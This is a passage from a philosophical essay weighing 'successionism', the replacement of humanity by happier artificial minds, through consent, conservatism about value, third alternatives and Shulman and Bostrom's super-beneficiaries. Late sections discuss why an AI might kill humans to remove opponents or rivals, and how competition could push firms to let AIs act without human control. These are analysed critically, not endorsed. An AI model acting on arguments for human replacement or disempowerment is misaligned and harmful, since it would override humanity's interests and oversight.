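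For this reason among others, McMahan rejects utilitarianism and accepts deontological constraints, which are rules against harming or killing people even when doing so would produce more good. These constraints protect everyone except those who have made themselves liable to harm, for example by trying to murder someone. Replacing humanity by force would violate them billions of times. But McMahan thinks no constraint is absolute, so replacing a person could in principle be permissible in extreme conditions. He expects it never will be in practice. A successionist could reply that a galaxy full of happy minds is as extreme a benefit as anyone could name. This is a real difficulty for McMahan, but the successionist would also have to show that the killing was necessary.

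### Who would have to agree

A peaceful replacement, within the limits Shiller sets on force, would kill nobody. It would still require a great many people to give up having children, and each of them would have to agree individually. If 90 per cent of a country voted to end human births, the other 10 per cent could still object if the state sterilized them, because the majority has no authority over their bodies.

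Dissenters might come under pressure. One commenter on *why i am not a successionist* finds it plausible that most people, after reflection, would see having an unenhanced child as a form of child abuse. A society that believed this might take children away or make life very hard for parents. Couples who stopped having children because of this pressure would not have freely consented.

Agreeing to have no children is also different from agreeing to human extinction. Many people choose not to have children while assuming that others will. A woman might choose this so she can put all her energy into running a school, and be horrified to learn that its present pupils would be the last. If everyone made her choice for her reasons, humanity would die out without anyone having agreed to extinction. To consent to replacement, people would need to know what everyone else was likely to do and what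 kind of minds would take our place.

The youngest people alive would also grow old with almost nobody younger than themselves, and their parents could not accept this on their behalf. When they grew up, they would have to be free to have human children. Humanity would therefore have to keep choosing replacement until the last people able to have children had decided not to have them.

### Whether life would keep its point

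Suppose everyone does agree, knowing all of this, and the last humans live long and comfortable lives. Mogensen points out in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that billions of people will die even if humanity survives, many of them horribly and too soon. The difference seems to be that others will outlive them, and he asks why that is so important.

Scheffler (2012), in *The Afterlife*, asks us to imagine that we will each live a normal lifespan, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after we die. Most of us would be deeply dismayed, although we would never experience the disaster, and we would not first weigh all the joy the asteroid would prevent against all the suffering. He explains this partly by saying that valuing something normally involves wanting it to last.

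Many projects would also lose their point. Cancer research is vulnerable because a cure may be a long way off, and because most of a cure's value lies in the many people it would help over a long period. Much political reform, building and environmental work depends on the future in at least one of these ways. Scheffler is less sure about art and scholarship, which have no such practical aim but are usually meant for an audience.

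The asteroid also kills everyone we love, which could explain much of our dismay. Scheffler therefore discusses a second case, from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which humanity becomes infertile and nobody dies early. A course handout from MIT OpenCourseWare (2019) quotes the novel's description of the result as "lassitude, depression, ill-defined malaise". People lose interest even in food, sex and nature, which they could enjoy as much as before. A review of *Death and the Afterlife*, the book in which Scheffler developed the lectures, points out that many people who expect no life after their own deaths still find plenty worth doing, yet we assume that the approaching end of the species would drive them to despair.

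All of this is conjecture, as Scheffler admits about his own thought experiment. A novel about infertility is not evidence of how people would behave. Even if he is right, neither of his cases includes successors, who could take over many of our projects. A mathematician who hopes that someone will finish her proof may not care whether a human does it. Artificial minds could look after forests, extend our physics and read our novels, possibly with more insight than we have. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's handout, traditions matter to Scheffler because they let us preserve what we value beyond our own lifetimes and see ourselves as its custodians. Artificial minds could become the next custodians of some traditions.

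Artificial minds could not take over all of humanity's projects and traditions. A cure for cancer would be useless to minds that could not get cancer, although it would help the last humans while they lived. Lullabies, recipes and jokes about ageing are an intermediate case, since artificial minds could preserve them perfectly but would have no use for them. A cook whose recipes survive only in an archive has some reason to feel that her tradition has ended.

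The despair would harm living people, so we can weigh it against the benefits. In the earlier example, it would cancel one generation's gain from better lives only if each living person lost at least 37.5 of their 60 units. Mild sadness would not come close, but the misery in James's novel might. However, the despair would end with the last humans, while the gains could continue for as long as the successors existed. An argument against replacement based only on how the last generations felt would therefore fail if those gains continued long enough.

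### Keeping a valuable thing

We might instead have reason to keep humanity because it is valuable, regardless of how anyone would feel about its end. Cohen (2011), in *Rescuing conservatism*, defends a bias in favour of keeping valuable things even when we could replace them with something more valuable. He says we can value a thing for more than the amount of value in it, either as the particular thing it is or because of its special relation to us. A historian might value a medieval church in the first way, and a couple who married there might value it in both ways.

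Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, quotes Cohen's example of someone who happily destroys a fine statue to make a slightly better one. Cohen thinks this treats the first statue as a mere "vessel of aesthetic value", worth keeping only until one with more value is available. Shiller's argument could likewise be said to treat humans as vessels of well-being. Artificial minds could hold more well-being, but Cohen wants us to care about the thing itself, and any successor to humanity would be a different thing.

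Nebel agrees that we should care about valuable things and not only their value, but he doubts that this alone gives us a reason to preserve them. Chalk drawings on a footpath can be beautiful, but we don't have to make them last forever. A pleasant sensation is good in itself, yet we would be glad to exchange it for a better one. So we still need to know whether humanity is something we have reason to preserve, like a statue, or something we would be glad to exchange for something better, like a sensation.

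Scheffler bases our reason for preserving a thing on our attachment to it. As Nebel explains Scheffler's view, we can be attached only to things we are acquainted with, so we cannot value a replacement that does not exist yet. This would protect humanity only temporarily, because if artificial minds lived among us for a century, people could become as attached to them as to other humans. Nebel also objects that we have reason to preserve things nobody is attached to, such as wilderness on planets that no one has visited.

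In Nebel's own version, something is worth preserving if it matters for its own sake and if continuing to exist is good for it. This gives us a strong reason to preserve living people, because most of us would be worse off if we died now. It gives no similar reason to create successors, since Nebel accepts that existing cannot be better for someone than never existing.

It is less clear how his version applies to a childless ending, in which no individual loses any years of life. For that ending to be bad on his version, humanity would need a good of its own, separate from the good of each human. Nebel is inclined to think that ecosystems and friendships have such a good. He says that ending a friendship is bad for the friendship, even if both people go on to make better friends. Ending humanity could be bad for humanity in the same sense. But those who think that only conscious beings can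 fare well or badly would say that a childless ending is bad for no one.

### The final value of humanity

Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, applies a similar idea to our species. He contrasts two reasons for ensuring that humanity survives. One is to maximize the number of happy lives. The other is that humanity has final value, meaning that it is valuable for its own sake and not for what it produces, as we might think a great work of art or a natural wonder is. The appropriate response to something with final value is to sustain it.

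A reason to maximize happy lives favours artificial minds if they can provide more of them, whereas a reason to sustain humanity requires only that it continue. Similarly, someone who loves the Welsh language wants people to go on speaking it but need not want everyone on Earth to do so. Frick, who has defended the procreative asymmetry, can therefore care about human survival without thinking that we have a reason to create each additional happy person.

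Whether artificial minds could preserve this value depends on what humanity is. Suppose our descendants kept their human bodies and lived contentedly, but lost language, curiosity and affection. Most people would say that something had ended, although biologists would still classify them as *Homo sapiens*. *‘Humanity’*, an essay on the term, notes that Frick asks what the survival of humanity means but gives no positive answer. The essay suggests that people often speak of humanity as if it were a corporate body, separate from the humans who compose it.

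Whether humanity could survive the replacement of all humans by AI depends on what "humanity" means. If it means a civilization, with its sciences, arts and institutions, artificial minds might become its newest members, as long as they learned its ways and cared about them. An Oxford college has replaced all its fellows many times since the Middle Ages and is still the same college. But if humanity means a species or a line of descent, artificial minds could not continue it, however closely they resembled humans.

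Both ideas have some appeal, and the contented cattle show that biology alone is not enough. But a college usually changes a few members at a time, and the old members teach the new ones. If it replaced all its fellows at once with outsiders who had read its archives, we might doubt that it had survived. Likewise, a successor that grew up within human culture over centuries would have a better claim to continue humanity than one a company trained in a few months.

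### Replacing a family

In *why i am not a successionist*, Nina Panickssery opposes replacing humanity because she prefers her own kind, as she prefers her own family to other people with similar traits. She would not sterilize or kill her relatives so that smarter, kinder and happier people could take their place. She does not claim that humans have any special value, and she agrees that it would be hard to justify a definition of value that required biological humans.

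The comparison explains why being better may not be enough. Parents who hear that a neighbour's daughter is cleverer and nicer than theirs do not want to swap. But the relatives in Panickssery's example are victims of force, which makes the example more persuasive than it should be. A closer parallel to a peaceful replacement would be a family whose members all choose to have no children and leave their house to a talented young stranger. Their cousins might be sad that the family had ended, but few people would say that anyone had done wrong.

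She accepts some kinds of succession. Our ancestors gradually became human, and she has no objection to further change if each generation comes from the last and approves of the next. She contrasts this with an imaginary history in which chimpanzees raise llamas for meat, and the llamas become intelligent and good, peacefully sterilize the chimpanzees and take over. The llamas might be admirable, but they are not the chimpanzees' descendants. She would perhaps even accept the descendants of an accurate computer simulation of her family, provided that everyone in it lived a full life that counted for its own sake. She wants to preserve a line of descent, which need not always run through biological bodies. A mind that a company built from scratch would be much more like the llamas than like a descendant.

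Commenters on *why i am not a successionist* question how much weight an inborn preference deserves. One says he has a hardwired desire to hurt people who oppose him, which he works hard to suppress. He also points out that people can love those they aren't related to. Before accepting any successor, he would want to meet it and see whether it gave him the same joy as watching a human child play and learn.

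He is right that being born with a preference does not justify it, though love for one's family, unlike vindictiveness, would probably survive reflection. His point about love is harder to answer, since adoptive parents love their children as their own. But adopting a child does not require them to give up the children they already have. Our capacity to love artificial minds is therefore a good reason to welcome them, but a much weaker reason to let them replace us.

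### An early end and the charge of bias

In *On becoming extinct*, Lenman (2002) doubts that an early extinction would be worse than a late one. Humanity will die out eventually, whatever we do, and he argues that from an impersonal point of view it does not matter when. We still have ordinary, personal reasons to care, because people want successors who will remember them and think about their work, and many want children to whom they can leave something they value. He thinks these wishes can be a central part of a good life, though people can take them too far.

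Artificial successors could satisfy people's wish to be remembered, perhaps better than human descendants do, since most of us know almost nothing about our great-great-grandparents. They would not satisfy people who wanted human children, but in a peaceful replacement everyone has agreed to give up having them.

Lenman's conclusion that a longer human history is no better impersonally than a shorter one is hard to accept if humanity has final value. We would think it odd for someone to treasure an ancient forest and not care whether it lasted ten more years or ten thousand. Chalk drawings are different because their artists expect them to fade, whereas nobody planned for humanity to end at a certain date. Successionists should also hesitate to cite Lenman, because his view would remove much of the reason for replacement along with one objection to it. If he is right about human history,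 it is hard to see why a long history of artificial minds would be better than a short one, or than none.

Successionists often reply that we think humanity worth keeping only because it is what we have. In 2006 Nick Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord proposed the reversal test to detect such status quo bias. If someone thinks that changing a quantity in one direction would be bad, the test is to ask them about changing it in the other. People who object to making humans more intelligent usually do not want to make them less intelligent either, so they have to explain why our present level is best. Bostrom and Ord accept that there may be a good reason, such as the risks or costs of changing.

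We can apply the test by imagining a flourishing artificial civilization a thousand years from now. Its members enjoy their lives and love one another. They study the humans who made them, who later died out peacefully. They find some frozen human embryos and learn to raise them. Should they stop making new minds of their own so that humanity can have the planet back?

Most people would probably say no. This may not be evidence of bias, though, because the artificial minds are happier than the humans would be, and the exchange would reduce total well-being. A fairer test would make the humans happier. Suppose that the artificial minds have a well-being of 60 each, the same number of humans would have 90 each, and everyone would have to make way voluntarily.

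| Should humans make way for happier artificial minds? | Should artificial minds make way for happier humans? | What would explain both answers |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Whoever would live better should have the resources |
| No | No | Valuable populations should continue once they exist |
| No | Yes | Humans have a special claim |
| Yes | No | Artificial minds have a special claim |

Someone who answers no to the first question and yes to the second favours humans as such and needs to defend that preference. They might argue that we have reason to restore what was there first. Nebel thinks that if we had only a forgery of a lost book by Aristotle, and could recover the original by destroying the forgery, we would have reason to do so. But he adds that we may have reason to keep a replacement that also matters for its own sake, and a civilization of conscious minds has a far better claim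 to be kept than a forged book.

Cohen answers no to both questions, and the test does not refute him. People with status quo bias overrate what they have. Cohen admits that the replacement may be more valuable and still wants to keep the original, so he does not make this mistake. *Warrants to conserve* (2021) goes further, arguing that some features of a thing directly justify conserving it, and that this avoids status quo bias altogether. If humanity and the artificial civilization both had such features, each would deserve to continue.

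Panickssery can give the same two answers for a different reason. In the comments on *why i am not a successionist*, she says it would be strange to tell other people to prefer her family to their own, but she expects us to agree that everyone may prefer their own. The artificial minds could say the same about themselves. Her preference therefore gives us a reason to continue without giving humans special standing in the universe, since any other community could have the same kind of reason. If we understand Williams's loyalty to humans this way, it would not insult anyone else.

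The test does challenge people who defend humanity on the grounds that human life is better. If they would not ask happy artificial minds to give way to even happier humans, then the quality of human life is not their real reason for defending humanity.

### Small gains and astronomical ones

Cohen's bias in favour of existing valuable things has limits. It is wrong to destroy a fine statue for one that is slightly better, but a museum might reasonably give up a minor sculpture to save a hundred masterpieces. These reasons to keep humanity, with all its languages, families and unfinished projects, seem easily strong enough to outweigh a gain of a few per cent in average well-being.

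Larger gains from replacement are harder to outweigh. Suppose humanity's survival is worth an extra 10,000 billion units, beyond the well-being of the people in it. That would outweigh the 3,900 billion gained from one artificial generation, but three generations would gain 11,700 billion, and replacement would be better overall. Someone who saw no reason to create extra happy lives would count only the 300 billion that each generation gains from better lives, but even that would total more than 10,000 billion after 34 generations.

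A defender of humanity could reply that its value is renewed with each generation. If each further generation of human history were worth an extra 5,000 billion, artificial minds would not become the better choice after any number of generations on Earth. But if either humans or artificial minds could settle a thousand planets, the gain from choosing artificial minds would be a thousand times as large in each generation, while there would still be only one humanity to preserve.

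*Saving lives vs creating lives* reaches a similar conclusion without the total view. Like McMahan, it holds that our reasons to create new people are much weaker than our reasons to help existing ones, so paying people to have babies is no substitute for buying bednets that protect children from malaria. But it also holds that a vast number of weak reasons can add up to an overwhelming one, and uses this to argue for preventing human extinction, where the new people would be our descendants. If artificial lives would be better and far more numerous, the same reasoning favours creating them instead.

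People who reject this conclusion can deny that weak reasons add up in this way, as many who accept the asymmetry would. They can also accept that the reasons add up but deny that they create a duty. Panickssery's comparison best supports this second reply, because a couple who want a child do not ordinarily have to show that the child would be the best use of the world's resources. If couples have that freedom however much others would gain, replacement could be the better outcome because of its astronomical benefit, and every couple would still be entitled to refuse it.

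## The argument that a third alternative is usually better

Astronomical benefits count in favour of replacement only if humans would have to disappear for anyone to have them. If a town council wants to knock down the library and build a hospital, it is not enough to show that a hospital is worth more than a library. The council also has to show that there is nowhere else to put the hospital. Successionists have a similar burden, which we can set out as an argument:

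1. The usual case for replacement compares it with humanity as it is.
2. To be the best outcome, replacement would have to beat every outcome we could attain.
3. One attainable outcome may be a world with the same successors, living well, alongside humans who also live well.
4. If human lives add anything of value, that world is better than replacement unless keeping the humans costs more than they add.
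5. So replacement is the best outcome only if human survival costs more than it is worth.

The loss from keeping humans is whatever the successors would have to give up, including land, energy and safety. The gain is the well-being of the surviving humans, plus any value humanity has for its own sake. In the earlier scoring of whole futures, replacement scored 60 and a shared world 70. Suppose the successors' civilization is worth 60 when it has everything and 59 when humans keep a small part, and the humans add 11. Replacement would be better only if the humans' presence reduced the value of the successors' civilization by more than 11.

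How much the humans add depends on how we judge outcomes.

| Standard | Effect of adding humans who live well, but less well than the successors |
|---|---|
| Highest intelligence that anyone reaches | None |
| Total well-being, with resources to spare | Better |
| Total well-being, if successors could make better use of every resource | Worse |
| Average well-being | Worse |
| Variety of life and experience | Better |
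| What humans would want on reflection | Probably better |

People who admire successors for their intelligence or creativity have no good answer to the argument. A successor could carry consciousness as far as Faggella hopes while humans continued to live their lives, so he would need another reason to want humans gone.

Shiller's answer is his premise about finite resources, which is meant to rule out the shared world. On the earlier figures, keeping 100 million humans would reduce total well-being by slightly less than 1 per cent, so a strict total utilitarian who accepted the premise should prefer a world without them. The average view counts against keeping the humans even if they use nothing that anyone else wants, because adding 100 million humans at 60 to 50 billion artificial minds at 90 lowers the average to about 89.94. Supporters of either view could still prefer a different third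 alternative, in which humans changed until they lived as well and as efficiently as the successors.

According to *The standard case for delaying AI*, a consistent utilitarian should give moral weight to all sentient beings, whether human or artificial. This impartiality rules out favouring humans because they are human, but it also requires counting their well-being in full, so it does not by itself count against them.

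### Santa Claus and the false dilemma

Yudkowsky (2007), in *The Third Alternative*, considers the claim that telling children Santa Claus exists is a Noble Lie, justified because it gives them a sense of wonder and encourages them to behave. He argues that even if the lie is better than doing nothing, it may not be the best policy, because parents could inspire wonder with science fiction novels or a trip to a Space Shuttle launch, and could encourage good behaviour with praise. Treating the lie and doing nothing as the only options is a false dilemma.

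Yudkowsky is mainly interested in why people miss the other options. Nobody can compare every house in a city, so house hunters have to stop looking at some point. He thinks we often choose that point to suit ourselves. We keep looking for a better policy when the one we've found helps others but is inconvenient for us, and stop at once when it does some good and is convenient. He therefore warns against arguing that a policy is "defensible rather than optimal".

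He suggests asking whether we would be glad to find a better policy or a little reluctant to give up the one we have. He also recommends spending five timed minutes thinking of wild alternatives, without deliberately choosing only bad ones.

A successionist could try the question about reluctance by imagining proof that the successors would flourish just as well if humans stayed. This would not disappoint someone who cared only about the successors, so anyone it did disappoint might want humans gone for another reason, or might have needed replacement to be good to feel at peace with building dangerous technology. But this only tests motives, and a person who failed the test could still be right. It is also no reason to dismiss Shiller, who did consider alternatives, including small communities of surviving humans.

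In the comments on *The Third Alternative*, the economist Robin Hanson said he had tried to think of a better noble lie than Santa Claus and failed, because the story achieves several related goals at once. Yudkowsky replied by redesigning the story to teach children scepticism. In his version, Santa would reward children only for believing in him, and parents would answer their doubts with vaguely plausible excuses. He asked why the existing myth should be the best for any purpose when nobody had designed it for that purpose.

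Hanson's objection is more serious when applied to replacement. Replacement is also a package, since it would end human wars and factory farming as well as make room for happier minds. If humans stayed, some of those evils might continue. But Yudkowsky's reply works here too. We could close factory farms without getting rid of people, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if replacing humanity were the best way to close them.

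Another commenter, Kaj Sotala, pointed out that Yudkowsky's options were compatible, since parents could tell their children about Santa, buy them the novels and take them to the launch. This is a fair criticism of the example, but it helps the argument about replacement, where the third alternative is usually to have both things.

### From Santa Claus to superintelligence

Yudkowsky's essay does not discuss AI, but Bailey (2007), in *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?*, raised a similar question about AI that year. He was reporting on a conference held by the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, whose chief goal was to make sure that any smarter-than-human AI would be friendly to humans. Bailey asked whether a superintelligence would keep humans as pets or turn the whole Earth, including us, into computronium (matter arranged to do as much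 computing as possible), and then wrote, "Or is there a third alternative?"

Writers in the same circle listed answers to common objections. In *14 objections against AI/Friendly AI/The Singularity answered*, which he has since marked as outdated, Sotala argues that a superintelligence could care about us even though we are less intelligent, since people value animals, cars and good books, none of which is as intelligent as a person. This is a reason to think that successors could be willing to share the world, but Sotala does not discuss whether replacement would be good. McCabe (2008), in *Singularity Objections*, calls the Singularity "a worthwhile goal for the human species" even if it takes thousands of years, which suggests that he expected humans to be there to enjoy it.

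GOOD's *Is superhuman intelligence feasible, or even desirable?* treats replacement as a danger. It accepts that a more intelligent species could replace us and that people will probably create superintelligence eventually. It recommends studying the matter carefully and making "purposeful moves in the right direction" rather than trying to hold superintelligence off forever.

Yudkowsky and Soares come closest to the argument in their online supplement. In If Anyone Builds It, they favour one day building minds that surpass humanity but reject killing humans in the process. They also doubt that an AI that killed us would be conscious or would fill the universe with anything of value. Even if those doubts were wrong, their objection to the killing would still have force, because superintelligences could be just as happy living alongside humans.

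### How easy the alternative is

It is easy to think of an outcome better than replacement but harder to specify one. The humans kept as pets in Bailey's scenario would have survived, yet some people would rather see humanity die out in peace than live like that. A commenter on *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI* distinguishes a world where humans receive less than 1 per cent of all income but live well from one where AIs keep them poor and oppressed, and finds the first acceptable and the second much worse. A plan that required only human survival could lead to either of these third alternatives.

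A full specification would also have to settle who governs, how many children people may have, and what happens to planets that nobody has claimed. On the related question of what a Friendly AI should do, Sotala admits that "we don't even know what exactly should be implemented". But successionists have much the same problem, because they need successors who are conscious, live well and treat one another decently. Someone who knew how to design minds that respected one another's interests would probably have to add fairly little to make them respect humans' interests too.

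Another difficulty is that an attempt to reach the better outcome may fail. Suppose again that the present course is worth 10, replacement 60 and a shared world 70, and that a failed attempt at either leaves us on the present course. Success would then gain 50 with replacement and 60 with a shared world, so it is better to aim for the shared world if that attempt is more than five-sixths as likely to succeed as an attempt at replacement. If replacement had a 60 per cent chance of success, the shared world would need more than 50 per cent. If the shared world were worth only 61, it would need about 59 per cent, so a slight improvement on replacement would justify very little extra risk of failure.

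These figures overstate the value of attempting replacement, because people could not return to the present course if they had replaced themselves with the wrong successors. Suppose that a failed replacement leaves a world of unfeeling machines, worth 0. An attempt at replacement with a 60 per cent chance of success is then worth 36 on average. An attempt at a shared world worth 70 does better if its chance of success is above about 43 per cent and failure returns people to the present course. But sharing could also fail irreversibly, and if that failure was worth 0 too, the attempt would need a chance of just over 51 per cent.

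### Taking the third option away

People can also use a third alternative to avoid an uncomfortable question. In a familiar thought experiment, a doctor could save ten dying patients by killing a healthy traveller and giving them his organs. Some might answer that the patients' bodies would probably reject the organs, or that the patients could draw lots so that one of them dies to save the other nine. Scott Alexander responds to such answers by imagining the least convenient possible world, where the traveller's organs match all ten patients and no one else's would work. We then have to say whether killing him would be wrong, and why.

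The hardest case for opponents of replacement is one in which humans and artificial minds cannot share a world. Suppose that a remote planet can support one more generation of ten thousand, who may be either human children or artificial minds with better lives. Nobody can leave, a mixed population would die, and the people already there will be comfortable either way. Shiller would choose the artificial minds, while Panickssery could choose the children because they are her own kind. Someone who had opposed replacement only because sharing was better would have no argument against Shiller here, which shows that they had no objection to replacement itself.

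Successionists also face a hard case, in which human survival takes nothing from the successors. Suppose the surviving humans all live on one small planet that no successor wants, in a galaxy with millions of better ones, and threaten nobody. If the planet had no other use, Shiller's argument would give him no reason to want them gone. A successionist who still wanted them gone would have to say that human lives were worth less than nothing, or that the mere presence of humans spoiled the universe. Either claim is much harder to defend than the claim that happier minds would make better use of scarce resources.

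These cases are a good way to find out what people value. To use them as a guide to policy, we would need evidence that our situation is like the remote planet's. A real doctor with ten dying patients should ask about lotteries, other donors and artificial organs before considering killing a traveller. If we got used to thinking about cases with no third alternative, we might forget to look for one in real life.

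### A narrow target

Improving on replacement may be much easier than finding the best outcome. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) argues that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the value that is possible. The essay is part of *Better Futures* (2025), a series by the philosopher William MacAskill, who thinks that both survival and improving the futures in which we survive deserve attention.

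They measure value with gambles. One future is more than twice as good as another if a 50–50 gamble between the first and near-term extinction is better than a guarantee of the second. Their benchmark is the "best feasible future", which is at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. A "mostly-great" future has at least 50 per cent of that future's value, and a near-best future, which they call a "eutopia", has at least 90 per cent.

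Moorhouse and MacAskill compare reaching a eutopia to sailing to an uninhabited island. The expedition is more likely to succeed if the island is large and close, if the ship navigates well, or if the crew can send out several smaller boats. *No Easy Eutopia* examines how large the island is and concludes that it is probably small.

History partly supports this. For thousands of years, most people lived in societies that practised some combination of slavery, the subjugation of women and cruel punishment, and often even the victims did not see that these practices were wrong. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the suffering of farm animals today may cancel most or all of the gains in human well-being. People with other moral views point to other catastrophes, such as abortion, the decline of religion, extreme inequality or the destruction of nature. These views cannot all be right, but on nearly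 every view the present world has lost much of the value it could have had.

The paper then describes a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion wonderfully happy people. They are free to live as they like, war has ended, the Earth is a natural paradise, and animals and artificial beings suffer very little. Many people would think this is as good as a future could be, but it could still have a flaw that lost most of the possible value. If value depends on scale, a flourishing galaxy could be worth billions of times more than a single flourishing solar system. People might own digital minds and treat them much worse than they should. Or they might give those minds the vote and soon become a small minority, which would be a catastrophe if human values are distinctively important. They might also fill the world with blissful minds that had no friends, knowledge or freedom. A hedonist would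 approve of that, but people who value those things would consider it a terrible waste.

Moorhouse and MacAskill explain why one flaw can remove so much of a future's value by treating that value as the product of many factors. A future that scored 80 per cent on each of five factors would have only about 33 per cent of the greatest possible value. If it scored zero on any factor, it would have no value.

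If they are right, replacement as its supporters usually describe it is unlikely to be close to the best outcome. The successors could be happy but all alike, or brilliant but unfeeling. Keeping humans alive alongside them might not help much. If the successors filled a galaxy with the wrong kind of mind, a comfortable human settlement on Earth would not make up for it. The third alternative could therefore be better than replacement and still achieve only a tiny part of what was possible.

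Moorhouse and MacAskill measure futures by gambles, and they accept that, if they are right, a 60 per cent chance of eutopia with a 40 per cent chance of extinction would be better than the certainty of many futures that strike us as wonderful. Many people will reject this conclusion. Someone who finds it reckless can hold that a wonderful future is worth more than 60 per cent as much as a eutopia. Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that it is surprisingly hard to state a plausible moral view that is so easy to satisfy.

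*Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* warns against thinking of a future as barren just because it has only a tiny fraction of the value of the best one. Our own world with all its pain removed might have no more than that, and most of us would be delighted to live in it.

### A future for unenhanced humans alone

The argument also applies to people who want a future with only unenhanced humans. They tend to compare that future with human extinction, which most people consider much worse. To be the best outcome, it would also have to be better than a future in which humans lived just as well and artificial minds flourished on planets that no human wanted. On the total view, it would be vastly worse. It would probably be worse from the humane standpoint too, if people on reflection would welcome minds unlike their own as long as those minds displaced nobody.

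Someone who accepts the procreative asymmetry can say that the empty planets are no loss, because we have no reason to fill them with happy minds. The two futures would then be equally good in this respect, so the humans-only future would still not be better. People who are already alive might also want to change themselves, for example to avoid dementia. A future that forbade this would be worse for them, even on the strict person-affecting view.

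Carson's proposal, in which AI remains a tool and humans decide what to do with it, is easier to defend. It does not forbid anyone to improve their own life, and if the tools felt nothing, nobody would have to worry about mistreating them. But Carson compared it only with Faggella's future. He would also have to compare it with a world where humans kept their freedom and some artificial minds had good lives. He could reply that this shared world is not available, because such minds might not leave humans free for long and so would be too dangerous to create.

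### When the argument fails

If humans and superintelligent AIs could not live together for long, a shared world would end in one of the outcomes it was supposed to improve on. *But why would the AI kill us?* suggests that an AI might kill us to remove clever opponents or to stop us from creating other AIs. These are good reasons to fear an AI that does not care about us, but they are less convincing for the successor that successionists hope for. A benevolent superintelligence could prevent people from building rivals without killing them, just as governments restrict dangerous weapons without killing everyone who might build one. But if surviving humans would start a war that ruined the successors' civilization, their survival could do more harm than good.

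The argument can also fail without any conflict if value is linear, meaning that it rises in proportion to resources without limit. If successors turned each unit of resources into more value than humans could, the resources that kept a human alive would always produce more value in some other use. The value lost by keeping humans alive might be extremely small. A commenter on the same essay guesses that an AI would gain between one part in a trillion and one part in a billion more resources by killing humanity, although sparing humanity would also require it to slow down to keep the Earth habitable. Someone who cared only about total value would have to prefer replacement even for so small a gain, but giving human survival a little value of its own could change that conclusion.

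Even if a shared world is possible and would be better, we may be unable to steer towards it. Sotala imagines two rival corporations or nations, each with an AI that gives advice and carries out only the tasks that humans choose. The humans need time to make decisions, so a side that lets its AI act alone can react much faster than the other. Sotala thinks the temptation to do this would be immense. If he is right, competition could make it very hard to keep Carson's tools as tools, even if everyone involved would have preferred to.

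Suppose a programmer knows that her company will create some successor to humanity whatever she does, and that she can influence only what it is like. She would do well to make it conscious, kind and capable of happiness. Telling her that a world shared with humans would be better would not help her. But very few people are in her position, and most who think they are cannot be sure of it. Someone who overestimates their own helplessness might pass up a chance to save everyone.

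According to *Summary of William MacAskill’s “Better Futures”*, MacAskill suggests that people who have some influence over the future but do not know which outcome to aim for should work towards "viatopia", a temporary state in which society can guide itself towards a near-best future. This requires less knowledge than aiming directly at a eutopia, because nobody has to choose the final outcome yet. It still requires enough control to stop one company or government from choosing it for everyone else.

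## Dividing resources between humans and artificial minds

We could divide the available land, energy and raw materials between humans and artificial minds instead of leaving everything to one group. The two groups might want such different amounts that humans could live very well on a share the artificial minds would hardly miss. Shiller proposed a small version of this, a token population of humans kept for the sake of diversity, but there are stronger reasons for giving humans a share.

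### Super-beneficiaries

In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a "utility monster", a creature that gains far more from anything we give up than we lose by giving it up. Utilitarianism seems to require sacrificing everyone to it, which Nozick thought was an embarrassment for the theory. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, argue that AI could make such creatures real. They find the word "monster" offensive and prefer "super-beneficiary", a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being.

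Part of the advantage would be cost, because computer hardware will probably become much cheaper than the food, housing and medicine that a human body needs. If the energy that keeps one person alive for a month could run ten artificial minds for a year, it would support 120 times as much life. With enough hardware, an artificial mind could also think thousands of times faster than a brain, and so experience thousands of years in one calendar year.

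Artificial minds might also have better experiences. Boredom and tolerance dull human pleasures but need not affect artificial ones. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that evolution may have made our worst pains stronger than our greatest pleasures, because a few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of having offspring, while no single meal or sexual act can improve them nearly as much. Designers of artificial minds need not copy this pattern, and could make pleasure as intense as the pain of the worst torture.

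Super-beneficiaries are possible even if well-being isn't pleasure. If well-being consists of getting what you want, designers could make minds that want only for there to be at least fourteen stars. If that desire seems too trivial to count, they could make minds that want love and knowledge, and satisfy those desires with few resources in virtual reality. This assumes that machines can have lives that go well or badly. If they can, there are so many ways for them to exceed human well-being that it would be surprising if none worked. The same methods could produce misery just as efficiently, so Shulman and Bostrom want any agreement about the future to include measures against it.

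*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* objects that the argument seems to confuse individuals with groups. A super-beneficiary is supposed to be an individual who gains more from a resource than any human could, but one reason given for expecting super-beneficiaries is that artificial minds could multiply quickly. The objection is fair, and the difference can matter. Someone who denies that many small claims add up to a large one could refuse to sacrifice a person for a billion ordinary artificial minds, but would find it harder to refuse a single mind with a billion times as much to gain as any one of them.

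People who reject utilitarianism also have reason to worry about large numbers of artificial minds. Suppose a government pays everyone a basic income because AI has taken their jobs. If artificial minds have an equal claim to the money and can copy themselves in minutes, an equal payment will soon be too small for any human to live on. If the government tries to give everyone an equal benefit instead, most of the money will go to minds that can live for a year on what a human needs for a day. And if every mind has a vote, the artificial majority will control taxes and property law. Humans could lose nearly everything under rules that most people now think fair, even if no one decides to replace them.

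### What each side would think of 0.01 per cent

Shulman and Bostrom compare three policies: giving all resources to humans, giving all resources to super-beneficiaries, and giving 99.99 per cent to super-beneficiaries and 0.01 per cent to humans. The table shows roughly how each side would score them, as a percentage of the best result it could hope for.

| Policy | Total utilitarians | Ordinary human point of view |
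|---|---|---|
| Everything to humans | Very low | 100% |
| Everything to super-beneficiaries | 100% | Close to 0% |
| 99.99% to super-beneficiaries, 0.01% to humans | About 99.99% | Perhaps over 90% |

The figure of 90 per cent seems reasonable only when we consider how rich the future might be. If artificial minds made the economy a million times as large as today's, 0.01 per cent of it would be a hundred times what humanity has now. The figure is still a guess about what people would want, and someone who thought that humans should rule the universe would score the division much lower.

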